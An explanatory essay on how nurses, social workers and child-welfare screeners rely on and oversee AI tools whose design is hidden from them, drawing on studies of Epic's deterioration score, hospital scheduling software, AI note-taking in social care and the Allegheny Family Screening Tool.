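# Trust and oversight by frontline practitioners of AI tools whose design they cannot inspect

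## What does it mean to rely on an AI tool that one cannot inspect?

Frontline practitioners such as nurses, doctors, social workers, caseworkers and teachers now do part of their work with AI tools, which use statistical patterns in data to score, flag, summarise or draft. Usually a company built the software and an employer bought it and chose its settings, but the practitioners act on its output and often answer for the result. How far they can trust these tools, and what they would need to oversee them, are questions for engineering psychology and philosophy as well as hospital research.

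On a ward at Stanford Hospital in 2021, for example, the electronic record system calculated a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, called the Epic Deterioration Index. Epic Systems sells both the score and the record system. A higher score meant a higher predicted risk that the patient would need a rapid response team or intensive care, go into cardiac arrest, or die. When a patient's score reached 65, the system automatically alerted the patient's nurse and physician. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), the alert included instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible reasons for a decline, and consider preventive steps, but it did not require any particular step.

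The nurse can see the alert, the checklist, the chart and the patient. She cannot tell from the number 65 how much each of the score's 31 clinical measures contributed to it, which patients Epic used to train the model, or how often an alert at that level turns out to be right. Epic has the formula and the training data. Stanford's analysts had tested the score on 6,232 of the hospital's patients, and they settled on 65 because precision and recall were both 20% at that level. About one flagged patient in five went on to worsen, and the score caught about one in five of those who did. Those figures would matter to a nurse deciding how much else to drop when the alert arrives.

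People who could not inspect the score still seem to have done some good with it. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it and estimated that the alert and the meeting together reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They found no clear effect on deaths and could not separate the score's contribution from that of the meeting. However, the nurse had no way of her own to tell this score from a worse one.

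### From developer to practitioner

Two organisations were involved in the Stanford score. Epic was both the developer, which built the model, and the vendor, which sold it. Stanford was the deployer, which put it to use. Tools that write text usually involve more companies, because the vendor builds its product on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained for many uses. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* (2025) describes a documentation tool on which Epic was working with Microsoft and with Abridge, a company that turns recorded conversations into notes. A nurse records her talk with the patient on a phone, the software puts details such as a pain score into the record, and she reviews them before filing.

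Each party's knowledge normally depends on its role. The developer of a general-purpose model knows roughly what data went into it and how it did on general tests, but has little idea which wards will use it. The vendor knows the instructions and filters it has added to the model, but may know only what the developer discloses about the model itself. The deployer knows its contract, its settings and its own patients, and, if it tested the tool, how the tool did on them. The practitioner knows the person in front of her. Information gets lost in both directions, so the nurse never learns about the training data, and the developer may never learn about the pain score that came out wrong.

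One practitioner can also rely on many such tools at once. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a single night shift, including a scheduling system, charting summaries and an "AI nurse" for discharging patients. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work untested tools into their routine with no guidance on who is responsible for an error.

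### Three senses of "inspect"

Inspecting a tool can mean reading its code or weights (the numbers a model uses to turn inputs into an output), seeing its test results, or probing its behaviour. Someone can probe a tool by running it on many cases and comparing the outputs with what happened, or by changing an input to see how the output changes. Someone can be able to inspect a tool in one of these three ways but not the others.

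Some tools are easy to inspect. The National Early Warning Score, a bedside score from the Royal College of Physicians, is openly available, so a nurse can recompute it by hand. Epic's score is proprietary, and in 2021 *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* noted that Epic had not publicly shared details of its structure, parameters or training. Later papers identify the model as an ordinal logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. This model is simple enough that a trained reader who had its weights could work out which measurement had pushed a patient's score over the threshold. Reading the weights of a large language model would not give her such an explanation, because there are billions of them and even the developer can interpret them only in part.

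An AI tool can be tested without access to its weights, but someone has to run the tests and share the results. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who will deteriorate above one who will not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) report in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* that Epic at first gave an average AUROC of 0.801, counting each hospital stay once. In late 2022 Epic switched to counting every prediction separately, and it then reported an average of 0.710. A nurse who saw either figure without the method behind it would not know how to interpret it. She also would not learn how well the score works for patients like hers, because Epic did not report results by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

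Byrd and colleagues learned some of this by testing the score. Their health system, at the University of Minnesota, had begun running it in 2020 without showing it to clinicians. They then compared more than five million predictions, for 13,737 patients in eight hospitals, with what happened to those patients. At a cutoff of 63.9, close to Stanford's, about one in 12 predictions above the cutoff was followed by deterioration. (Minnesota defined deterioration differently from Stanford, so this does not show that the score did worse there.) The score also caught a smaller share of deteriorating patients among American Indians and Alaska Natives than among white patients, at a ratio of 0.64, though that finding rests on only 33 cases.

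A ward nurse cannot do anything like this. She sees a handful of patients per shift. When an alert fires, she treats the patient, which changes the outcome she would need to judge the alert. She also should not enter an invented blood pressure in a live medical record to see how the score responds. So she may well lack all three kinds of inspection. The weights belong to Epic, the test results stay with the hospital's analysts unless somebody passes them on, and probing takes far more patients than she will ever look after.

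### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A practitioner who receives an alert from an AI tool she cannot inspect still has to decide what to do about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes that decision from her trust in the tool. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a tool, but time, workload and self-confidence also affect whether they do. For example, an operator may trust a machine but be too busy to switch it on.

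Nurses may also follow an alert they doubt because the protocol requires it or because departing from it could get them into trouble. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reported on a poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm, in August 2026. Two thirds used predictive risk alerts, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI. The poll is small, but it gives hospitals reason to be wary of inferring trust from how often nurses act on alerts, since that count measures only reliance.

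Philosophers have drawn the line in another place. For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to depend on that person's goodwill, which is why trust can end in betrayal and mere reliance only in disappointment. By that standard nobody trusts a risk score, since a logistic regression bears no one any goodwill. What a nurse can trust or distrust, in Baier's sense, is the people behind it: the company, or the managers who brought the tool in. Here the signs are poor, at least among unionised American nurses. In a nurses' union survey that Advisory Board (2024) reported, 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. (The union campaigns on the issue, so its respondents may be more critical than most.)

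Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the thing or person trusted. Onora O'Neill has long argued that calls for more trust miss the point, because trust is worth having only where it is well placed. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, a systematic review, likewise warns that misplaced trust in hospital software can lead to deaths. Similarly, a senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust a tool until it had proved safe with his own hospital's patients.

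Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is for the case at hand. (In statistics, by contrast, a calibrated model is one whose predicted probabilities match the observed rates.) Lee and See speak of overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do and of distrust when it falls short. In their terms, trust has good resolution when it rises and falls with the tool's actual capability, and it is specific when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole tool. In the Minnesota results, Epic's score ranked patients well for the risk of death within 12 hours (an AUROC of 0.872) but much less well for the need for a ventilator within 72 hours (0.677), so no single level of trust fits both predictions. A nurse in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reported trusting AI only "50%" and still reasoning through each situation. The flat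 discount is cautious, but any calibration comes from the case-by-case reasoning.

Over-reliance means acting on a tool more than its reliability warrants. Senior nurses in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* described ward staff who suspected a patient was getting worse but did not act because the risk score had not reached the threshold for a response. One nurse said she often had to push her staff to call the emergency team for patients whose heart rate was quite high but still below the trigger. These accounts are recollections about colleagues and cannot show how often this happens.

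Under-reliance is the opposite failure, leaving a tool's good output unused. The usual hospital example is the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The review *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reports that professionals named frequent false alarms, and the resulting fatigue, among their reasons for not accepting such alerts. Much of that wariness may be sensible, but it becomes under-reliance when a nurse dismisses a correct alert along with the false ones. At the bedside, she may be unable to tell them apart.

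### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and oversight

Two terms from psychology name tendencies that can lead people into these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a human being. (Experiments disagree about how general it is, and in some of them people prefer the algorithm's advice.)

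It is easy to mistake an error in relying on a tool for evidence of a cognitive bias, which puts the blame on the practitioner. A nurse who follows a bad alert because her hospital forbids her to depart from it is over-relying, but her judgment may be fine. A nurse who stops answering an alarm that is usually false need not be averse to algorithms, since she might well ignore a colleague with the same record. A course on cognitive bias would do little in either case, but changing the hospital's rule or the alarm's threshold might help.

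Human oversight, a term also used in AI laws, means that a person monitors the tool and can question, correct or stop it. Practitioners cannot always intervene in these ways. In the union survey that Advisory Board reported, 40% of nurses whose workplaces automatically predicted patients' outcomes and risks said they could not change the scores to reflect their own clinical judgment.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, argued that monitoring an automated system is close to the hardest job a person can be given. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching that the system is working and taking over when it is not.

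Operators have trouble both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so the plant needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs to be better than average because something has already gone wrong. Lee and See mention a case of this kind, in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in before it ran aground.

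The deepest of Bainbridge's ironies is that the plant's owners install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The operator cannot verify the decisions in real time because the computer weighs more factors than he can, and does so faster. He can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis he would accept or refuse it.

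A ward nurse is better placed than a control-room operator in that the patient gives her evidence independent of the score. She also keeps practising her skills as long as the alert supplements her own assessment rather than replacing it, but this is not assured. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes predictions that direct nurses' care, sometimes before they have evaluated the patient. The documentation tool is closer to Bainbridge's plant, because the nurse's remaining task is to read and approve entries that are mostly right, which is similar to keeping a log.

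According to Bainbridge, a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer makes them by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where that is not the most efficient way technically. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins. The nurse with an alert at 65 and a patient who looks well is in that position.

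## Why do practitioners see so little of how their AI tools are built and introduced?

The nurse with an alert at 65 lacks several kinds of information, and different people would have to supply them. Epic could publish the weights of its deterioration score. Stanford's analysts could tell her that about one alert in five is right. If the tool were a large language model, nobody could fully explain to her how it reached its output, because nobody fully understands how such models do this.

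The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, describes three forms of opacity that help explain why practitioners see so little of how their AI tools are built. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state that gains from hiding its methods. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. The third comes from the way learned models work at scale. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities at once to reduce the model's errors, and the resulting patterns need not match any concept a person would use. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that rejects a message by adding up small weights on individual words, whereas a person would recognise the message as a familiar scam.

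Burrell was writing about algorithms, so her list leaves out some mundane reasons why a nurse may know little about a tool. The nurse's employer may not have mentioned that it switched the tool on, or that the tool changed last month. A gap in the nurse's knowledge is a scientific problem only when nobody can know the answer. Otherwise, somebody has withheld the information or failed to pass it on.

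### Trade secrets and contract terms

Trade secret law generally protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, but only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that gave every customer its model's weights without conditions could lose that protection. Vendors therefore tell hospitals only what they must, under confidentiality clauses. These clauses give hospitals a reason to limit the information to a small group of staff, which is unlikely to include ward nurses.

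Contracts can also restrict what customers may say about a product. American doctors complained for years about "gag clauses" in contracts for record systems, and Congress restricted them in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the act, a developer that wants federal certification for its record software may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it, though the developer can still protect its intellectual property. The Minnesota and Stanford teams both published their tests of Epic's score, so contract terms do not explain why a nurse has never heard the results for that product.

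A vendor could publish how its tool was built, but rivals might copy its work. A hospital big enough to insist could make disclosure a condition of purchase, though it might pay more or lose a bidder. Legislators could require the same disclosure of every vendor, for instance through model cards (short standard documents about a model), so that openness does not put a company at a disadvantage. They would have to pay for enforcement.

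### How much secrecy is justified?

Vendors have a serious intellectual property argument for keeping their models secret. Collecting and cleaning hospital records is expensive, and the product may be a short list of numbers. Epic's score is a regression on 31 clinical measures, so a competitor who had the weights could quickly build a working copy. If copying were that easy, fewer companies would pay for the work. The National Early Warning Score is public, but its publisher, the Royal College of Physicians, does not depend on selling it.

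That argument justifies withholding the weights and the raw data, but not how often an alert is right at a given cutoff, which version is running, or which patients the developer left out of its tests. Knowing that Stanford's alert had a precision of 20% would not help a competitor build one. The competitor might use the figure in a sales pitch, and fear of that probably explains some of the reluctance to publish results. That fear is understandable, but it has little to do with protecting an invention.

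This reluctance can hurt buyers. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts how Epic's sepsis algorithm spread through American hospitals before evaluators found that it was much less accurate than Epic had advertised. Epic points to clinical studies in which the model improved outcomes, and says its second version is better. With independent results, hospitals could have debated the algorithm's performance before buying it. Hospitals also can't count on industry bodies to press for openness. The Coalition for Health AI set out to offer evaluation frameworks that technology firms and hospitals had developed together. According to Wells (2026), in *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, it failed to produce independent benchmarks and now lists "protecting intellectual property" among its priorities.

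A vendor also has reason to hide its defences. A tool built on a language model works from written instructions and filters, and someone who knows their exact wording can more easily write text that gets round them. Training data raises a privacy problem too, because attackers have induced models to repeat parts of it. So a vendor can reasonably refuse to release the instructions, filters or training data. But telling a social worker that a transcription tool does badly with strong accents would give an attacker almost no help.

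Gaming is a worry wherever the people who supply the data want a particular result. If a council published its formula for spotting benefit fraud, dishonest claimants could shape their answers to fit. The same could happen with staffing software. National Nurses United, an American nurses' union, describes a system that analyses what nurses have charted every four to five hours and predicts the staffing for the next shift. A nurse who knew which entries raised the forecast could make more of them.

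However, nurses at the hospital group Kaiser Permanente say that Epic does not properly count the hours that some treatments take, such as continuous bladder irrigation, which requires repeated visits to the patient's room. If they could see the formula, they could show management what it leaves out. Secrecy stops them from doing so, and it may not prevent much cheating. TechTarget reported that 52% of nurses in the Black Book poll had changed the timing of their documentation or the sequence of care to avoid negative flags, presumably without having seen any formula.

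These arguments support letting a vendor keep its weights, training records and defences from the public, though an examiner bound to confidentiality could still look at them. Almost none of the information the Stanford nurse would use falls into these categories.

### Models that their own developers cannot fully explain

Publishing Epic's regression would nearly solve the problem. Reading it would take some statistics, but a hospital analyst could write a clear one-page explanation in a few hours. The technical illiteracy Burrell describes would be an obstacle here only if nobody did that work.

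Even the developer of a large language model can interpret it only in part, so no hospital or vendor can buy a full explanation of how it works. For predictions from a table of measurements, a hospital can choose a simpler model instead and may lose little accuracy. It cannot do this for drafting discharge summaries, because simpler models such as regressions cannot generate text.

A hospital can count a model's errors without understanding how the model produces them, so this limit is narrower than the phrase "black box" suggests. A display can also leave out things that people do know. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a study of radiologists who struggled with predictions that differed from their own judgment, partly because the interface gave them so little information. A fuller display would not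 have explained the model's internal workings, but it could have given the radiologists more information about the predictions they disagreed with.

Many vendors cannot inspect the models in their products either. A company that sells a documentation tool typically sends a nurse's recorded words to a general-purpose model on another company's computers and gets text back, without having access to the model's weights. If a hospital asks why the draft left out a symptom, the vendor can reword the instructions and try again, but it cannot trace the omission to its source.

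*AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports research from the London School of Economics on case notes that language models generated and summarised. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, and summaries more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. It remains unclear which models English councils are using. A council that knew which model its tool used could at least check whether researchers had found this bias in it.

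A vendor can easily name the model it uses. The model's developer could disclose more about training and testing, at some commercial and legal risk. The vendor could also run a model with public weights on its own machines. It would have to pay for the computing and maintain the model, and it would usually still not know exactly what was in the training data.

### Features and updates inside existing software

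Hospitals have an occasion to ask what is in a new product when they buy it, but they may never have one when a vendor adds an AI feature to software they already run. The contract is in place, staff learned the software years ago, and the feature appears as one more panel on a familiar screen. This route now appears to be common, since 77% of nurses in the Black Book poll used AI within record systems and decision-support software.

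Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* describes a long-running example at Kaiser Permanente's Californian hospitals, which introduced their record system with Epic in 2004. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United who worked there as a nurse, attributes her union's early suspicion of AI to its fight against older algorithmic tools, which managements had presented as an answer to nursing shortages. Nurses chart to document a patient's care, but long after they have learned to do so, staffing software can begin using the same entries to estimate how many nurses the next shift needs.

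A hospital could keep each new AI feature off until it has told the staff who will encounter it. This would delay useful features along with bad ones, and someone would have to read the release notes for every update, which takes up much of a person's job when the record system is large. The vendor could label AI features on the screen at almost no cost.

Tools also change after people have got used to them. Vendors correct faults, refit models to newer data, and switch to another general-purpose model when a developer retires the old one. Any of these changes can alter the errors a nurse has learned to expect. A nurse who had learned which of the first sepsis model's alarms to doubt would have had to start again with the second version, and she would have needed to know that it was in use.

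A change to an AI model can be hard to notice from outside. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that performance on some tasks had shifted markedly, though the model's name had not changed. Developers now commonly let vendors stay on a fixed, dated version for a while. This gives the vendor stable behaviour, but it misses improvements and has to move eventually. The vendor could also announce each change, which would take some staff time and might prompt awkward questions.

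Hospitals sometimes change how a tool works by accident. Reinmund and colleagues describe a hospital that changed the sensitivity of its test for troponin, a protein in the blood that indicates heart damage, while it was introducing a warning system for deteriorating patients. Nobody had altered the system's model, but the test results going into it were no longer on the scale it was built for. The laboratory knew about the change, but somebody had to realise that the people running the warning system needed to know too.

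### What nurses hear about their tools

Wells and Park set out to document tools that reach nurses in this way, in what they call a "seemingly covert integration" of AI into health care. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research centre openly critical of the industry. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the study consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June 2026, then a workshop with about 60 in September. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, which has criticised hospitals' use of AI.

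Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. HCA Healthcare, a hospital chain whose scheduling software the nurses criticised, replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's impact. This objection is fair against claims about frequency, but weaker against the claim that a nurse can be left not knowing who controls her schedule, since a single case is enough to show that.

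Wells and Park listed the AI tools in a nurse's day by combining those the focus groups named with industry and news sources, then refined the list using comments from the workshop. They included tools that learn patterns from data and left out older instruments such as the Braden scale, which assigns points by fixed rules that experts wrote. Nurses may not be able to tell the two kinds apart on a screen, because both can appear as a number beside a patient's name. A hospital could compile a better list than outsiders because it holds the contracts, but it would have to ask its vendors about features added in updates.

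The study's scheduling example is Timpani, software that more than 130 HCA hospitals use. It forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead from expected demand and nurses' preferences. Nurses in the study said it had given them six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and once left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his facility could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled the schedule, and he could reach them only through the Timpani app.

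HCA says that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. In an earlier presentation, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, the company said that a manager reviewed each generated schedule and that the work had fallen from 10 to 20 hours a month to one. Luke and HCA could both be right if a manager can make changes without Luke knowing that they have that permission. Trade secrecy would not explain why he doesn't know, because HCA says its own clinical and nursing leaders led the design, while Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied a development platform and engineers. So the people who designed Timpani's rules and the nurses who work its shifts have the same employer, and HCA could name someone with authority to change the schedule on every schedule.

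The software's effect on staffing is harder to settle. HCA says its staff get 98% of their shift preferences across millions of shifts a year. If each shift carried one preference, 20,000 preferences would go unmet for every million shifts, which could account for the nurses' complaints. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 Timpani users, from which the union concluded that the software makes understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. A nurse on an understaffed shift probably cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or a manager gave the software a tight budget. HCA could show her the forecast and the staffing target side by side, though it may not welcome the arguments that would follow.

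In the study, a nurse in Nevada with the pseudonym Alex said that his hospital had replaced the sitters who watched individual patients at risk of falling with one remote worker who watched patients across five facilities. Alex believed the worker was in Oregon and did not know how many patients that person watched. The number is hardly a trade secret, and it affects how far he can count on somebody noticing a patient who tries to get out of bed. The study also discusses Oxevision, a camera system that estimates patients' heart and breathing rates, which Wells and Park found in British psychiatric units and two American centres. Its maker, LIO, says it works with hundreds of inpatient facilities in the two countries. None of the nurses interviewed used Oxevision, so the interviews do not show what nurses on such wards know.

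The charting case concerns Epic, and the study opens with a composite night shift in which the nurse checks AI summaries and AI-generated orders for errors. Hospitals describe a more open introduction. TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* reports that nurses at the Florida hospital helped design the routine for Epic's dictation tool, wrote scripts and practised describing their examinations aloud before using it with patients. UCLA Health's *AI tools are reducing burnout* describes a small group of nurses testing a summary tool and sending comments to Epic. These are the hospitals' own accounts of small pilots. Nurses in a pilot know that the tool exists and whom to tell about a fault, but a hospital would have to make an effort to tell everyone who starts later.

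Sometimes nurses have trouble finding out whether a tool is AI. When twelve nurses at Montefiore in New York returned from a strike in February 2026, they had to use Datavant, software for sending patient information to insurers. They thought it was meant to clear a backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone, and the hospital laid them off in July. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that Montefiore denies replacing them with the software. A spokesperson called it a nonclinical program for paperwork and did not address whether it uses AI, though Datavant's website calls it an AI platform. The strike had won a contract with safeguards against AI (Thubron, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*), but nurses can hardly invoke such safeguards if their employer will not tell them which programs use AI.

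### Buyers who do not know what to ask

Managers and IT staff usually choose a tool well before practitioners see it. Reinmund and colleagues studied that side of the process at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a tool to prevent falls among older people. They spent more than 100 hours observing and held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators. They then compared their observations with 22 long-term studies of other tools and discussed those observations with 15 practitioners.

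Researchers have found that when people far from the point of care hold the authority, the design often misses details of practice. Managers may decide early on what the tool will predict, based on priorities such as long-term savings. In child welfare, for example, a caseworker may want to know whether a child is in danger now, while the tool predicts whether someone will eventrefer the family again. She may be unaware of this even if nobody hid it from her, because the project team made the choice before she arrived and the word "risk" on her screen doesn't show what they chose. A manager could add a one-sentence definition beside the score. Changing what the tool predicts would take much more work, which is a reason to involve practitioners before the purchase.

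The organisations that buy AI tools may themselves know little about them. In *Spending wisely*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, Machirori and Studman (2024) examined how British local authorities buy AI. Peters, in *Call for national AI procurement taskforce*, lists problems the research identified, including confusing guidance and an imbalance between councils and a private sector "often dominated by monopolies". The institute's *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024) reports that researchers analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and concluded that councils still lacked adequate support.

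*Responsibly buying AI*, a guide from the Local Government Association, the councils' membership body, lists skills that purchasing staff need help with, including questioning AI companies properly, understanding equality and data protection risks before buying, and writing contract clauses that let a council track what a product does in use. Without such a clause, a vendor can decline to report errors or changes after the sale, and a manager then has nothing to tell social workers who ask about them. To the social workers, this looks the same as trade secrecy, though the council might have obtained the information by asking for it before signing the contract.

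Councils could fix much of this by sharing questions, test results and contract clauses. Local Government Lawyer reports in *Thinktank calls for taskforce to tackle “significant” challenges* that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants a national taskforce to redesign how councils buy AI. That would cost public money and reduce local freedom somewhat, but a council with one overworked purchasing officer is in a poor position to bargain with a dominant supplier.

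### AI note-taking in British social work

Social workers have taken up AI note-taking tools quickly and mostly gladly. The tools record a meeting, transcribe it and summarise it in a standard template. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) write in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* that dozens of English authorities are piloting them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian policy charity CARE, cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that puts the number of local authorities using them in social care at 85.

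That research, *Scribe and prejudice?*, draws on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that councils adopted the tools because of financial pressure, staff shortages and paperwork. Almost all the social workers interviewed saw meaningful benefits, but Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care.

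A social worker who asks her council how good the tool is will therefore probably hear how much time it saves. The council may have no figure for how often summaries misstate what clients said, because nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require comparing a sample of summaries with the recordings, which takes staff hours and clients' permission. The errors can be serious, since CARE notes reports of false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

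The government's own example also emphasises time saved. In November 2026 it published what it called the first cross-sector guidance on AI in children's and adult social care, and it pointed to a pilot in Swindon. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, which matches the 63% cut in administrative time that the government reported. The average assessment conversation also fell, from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. This may be because social workers no longer had to stop and type, but clients may also have said less, and the times alone don't show whether they did.

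At Peterborough's council, staff instead developed their own assistant, Hey Geraldine, which draws on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist and has answered more than 1,200 questions. Staff there can know where its advice comes from, and perhaps even ask the therapist herself, whatever software it runs on. Few councils could afford to build all their tools this way.

Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study take full responsibility for the transcription tools, but vary significantly in how reliable and accurate they think the tools are. They take this responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). When the new guidance came out, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education,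 said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". The guidance is non-statutory, so it gives councils no new legal duty to do this.

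## What do practitioners know that the tool does not?

A social worker who knows little about how a tool was built may still know things that its developer and her employer do not. She has spoken to the family, or to the neighbour who reported them, while the tool has only what somebody entered in a database. The usual argument for leaving the decision with her is that she has contextual knowledge, meaning knowledge of a person, a place or a way of working that is absent from the tool's data. The closest studies of whether this knowledge improves decisions were done at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

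### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When a teacher or relative phones the hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener takes down the allegation and looks the family up in the county's records. She recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a caseworker to investigate, and a supervisor decides. State rules require an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but the staff have to choose for the rest. The records hold hundreds of items about each family, too many to go through on every call. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20.

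*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first version of the tool worked. One model estimated the probability that a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. Another estimated the probability that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The tool converted each probability into one of 20 bands and displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15. She could not tell from the number which child or which of the two events it referred to.

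The display labels scores from 1 to 9 low, 10 to 14 medium and 15 to 20 high. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, it shows a "mandatory screen-in", which a supervisor can override by documenting the reasons. The display does not explain the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the developers trained the models on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. The inputs covered demographics, earlier child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone named in a report.

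A second version of the tool replaced the first in November 2018. It dropped public benefits data, added birth records and, as staff had asked, included the broad type of allegation. Allegheny County (2024) said that screeners use the score alongside other information and always keep their discretion. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, lists the evaluations it commissioned. The statistical studies of screeners' decisions cover the first version, while the researchers who watched screeners at work in 2021 saw the second.

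### Kinds of contextual knowledge

Those researchers visited the office twice and watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Cheng and colleagues drew on the visits, as did Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Both papers describe several kinds of knowledge that led staff to disagree with a score.

Practitioners learn some facts that are never recorded in a database. In one case, the tool gave a low score, but the caller's allegations concerned a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the staff decided to investigate. Screeners also hear who is calling and can often guess why, but the tool has no field for a caller's motives.

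Records can be wrong, or incomplete in ways that depend on who the family is. One screener described a score that seemed high mainly because the report wrongly included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and past referrals raise the score. The records of those calls are accurate, but they are weak evidence that the child is in danger. A family that pays for a private therapist appears less in county data than one that uses a public clinic.

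Information also gets lost when caseworkers turn their impressions into ratings. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model with notes by the caseworkers who used it. More than 30 American states have adopted this instrument, and developers have since built it into more complex algorithms. The paper found significant discrepancies in how the scores and the notes represented a family's risk, and a model trained only on the scores would not have the information in the notes.

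A record may also be out of date. One screener judged a parent's old offences irrelevant because they were followed by a clean decade and other signs that the parent had "started a new life". Another complained that when anonymous callers repeated an allegation the agency had just investigated and closed, the tool rated the family high risk again.

Practitioners sometimes know what a decision would do to a particular person. A judge had told the agency to look into the family of a child who had appeared at a juvenile probation hearing, and the score came out at 20. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody, so she saw no use in an investigation. (Her reasoning would be weaker if the family had other children at home.)

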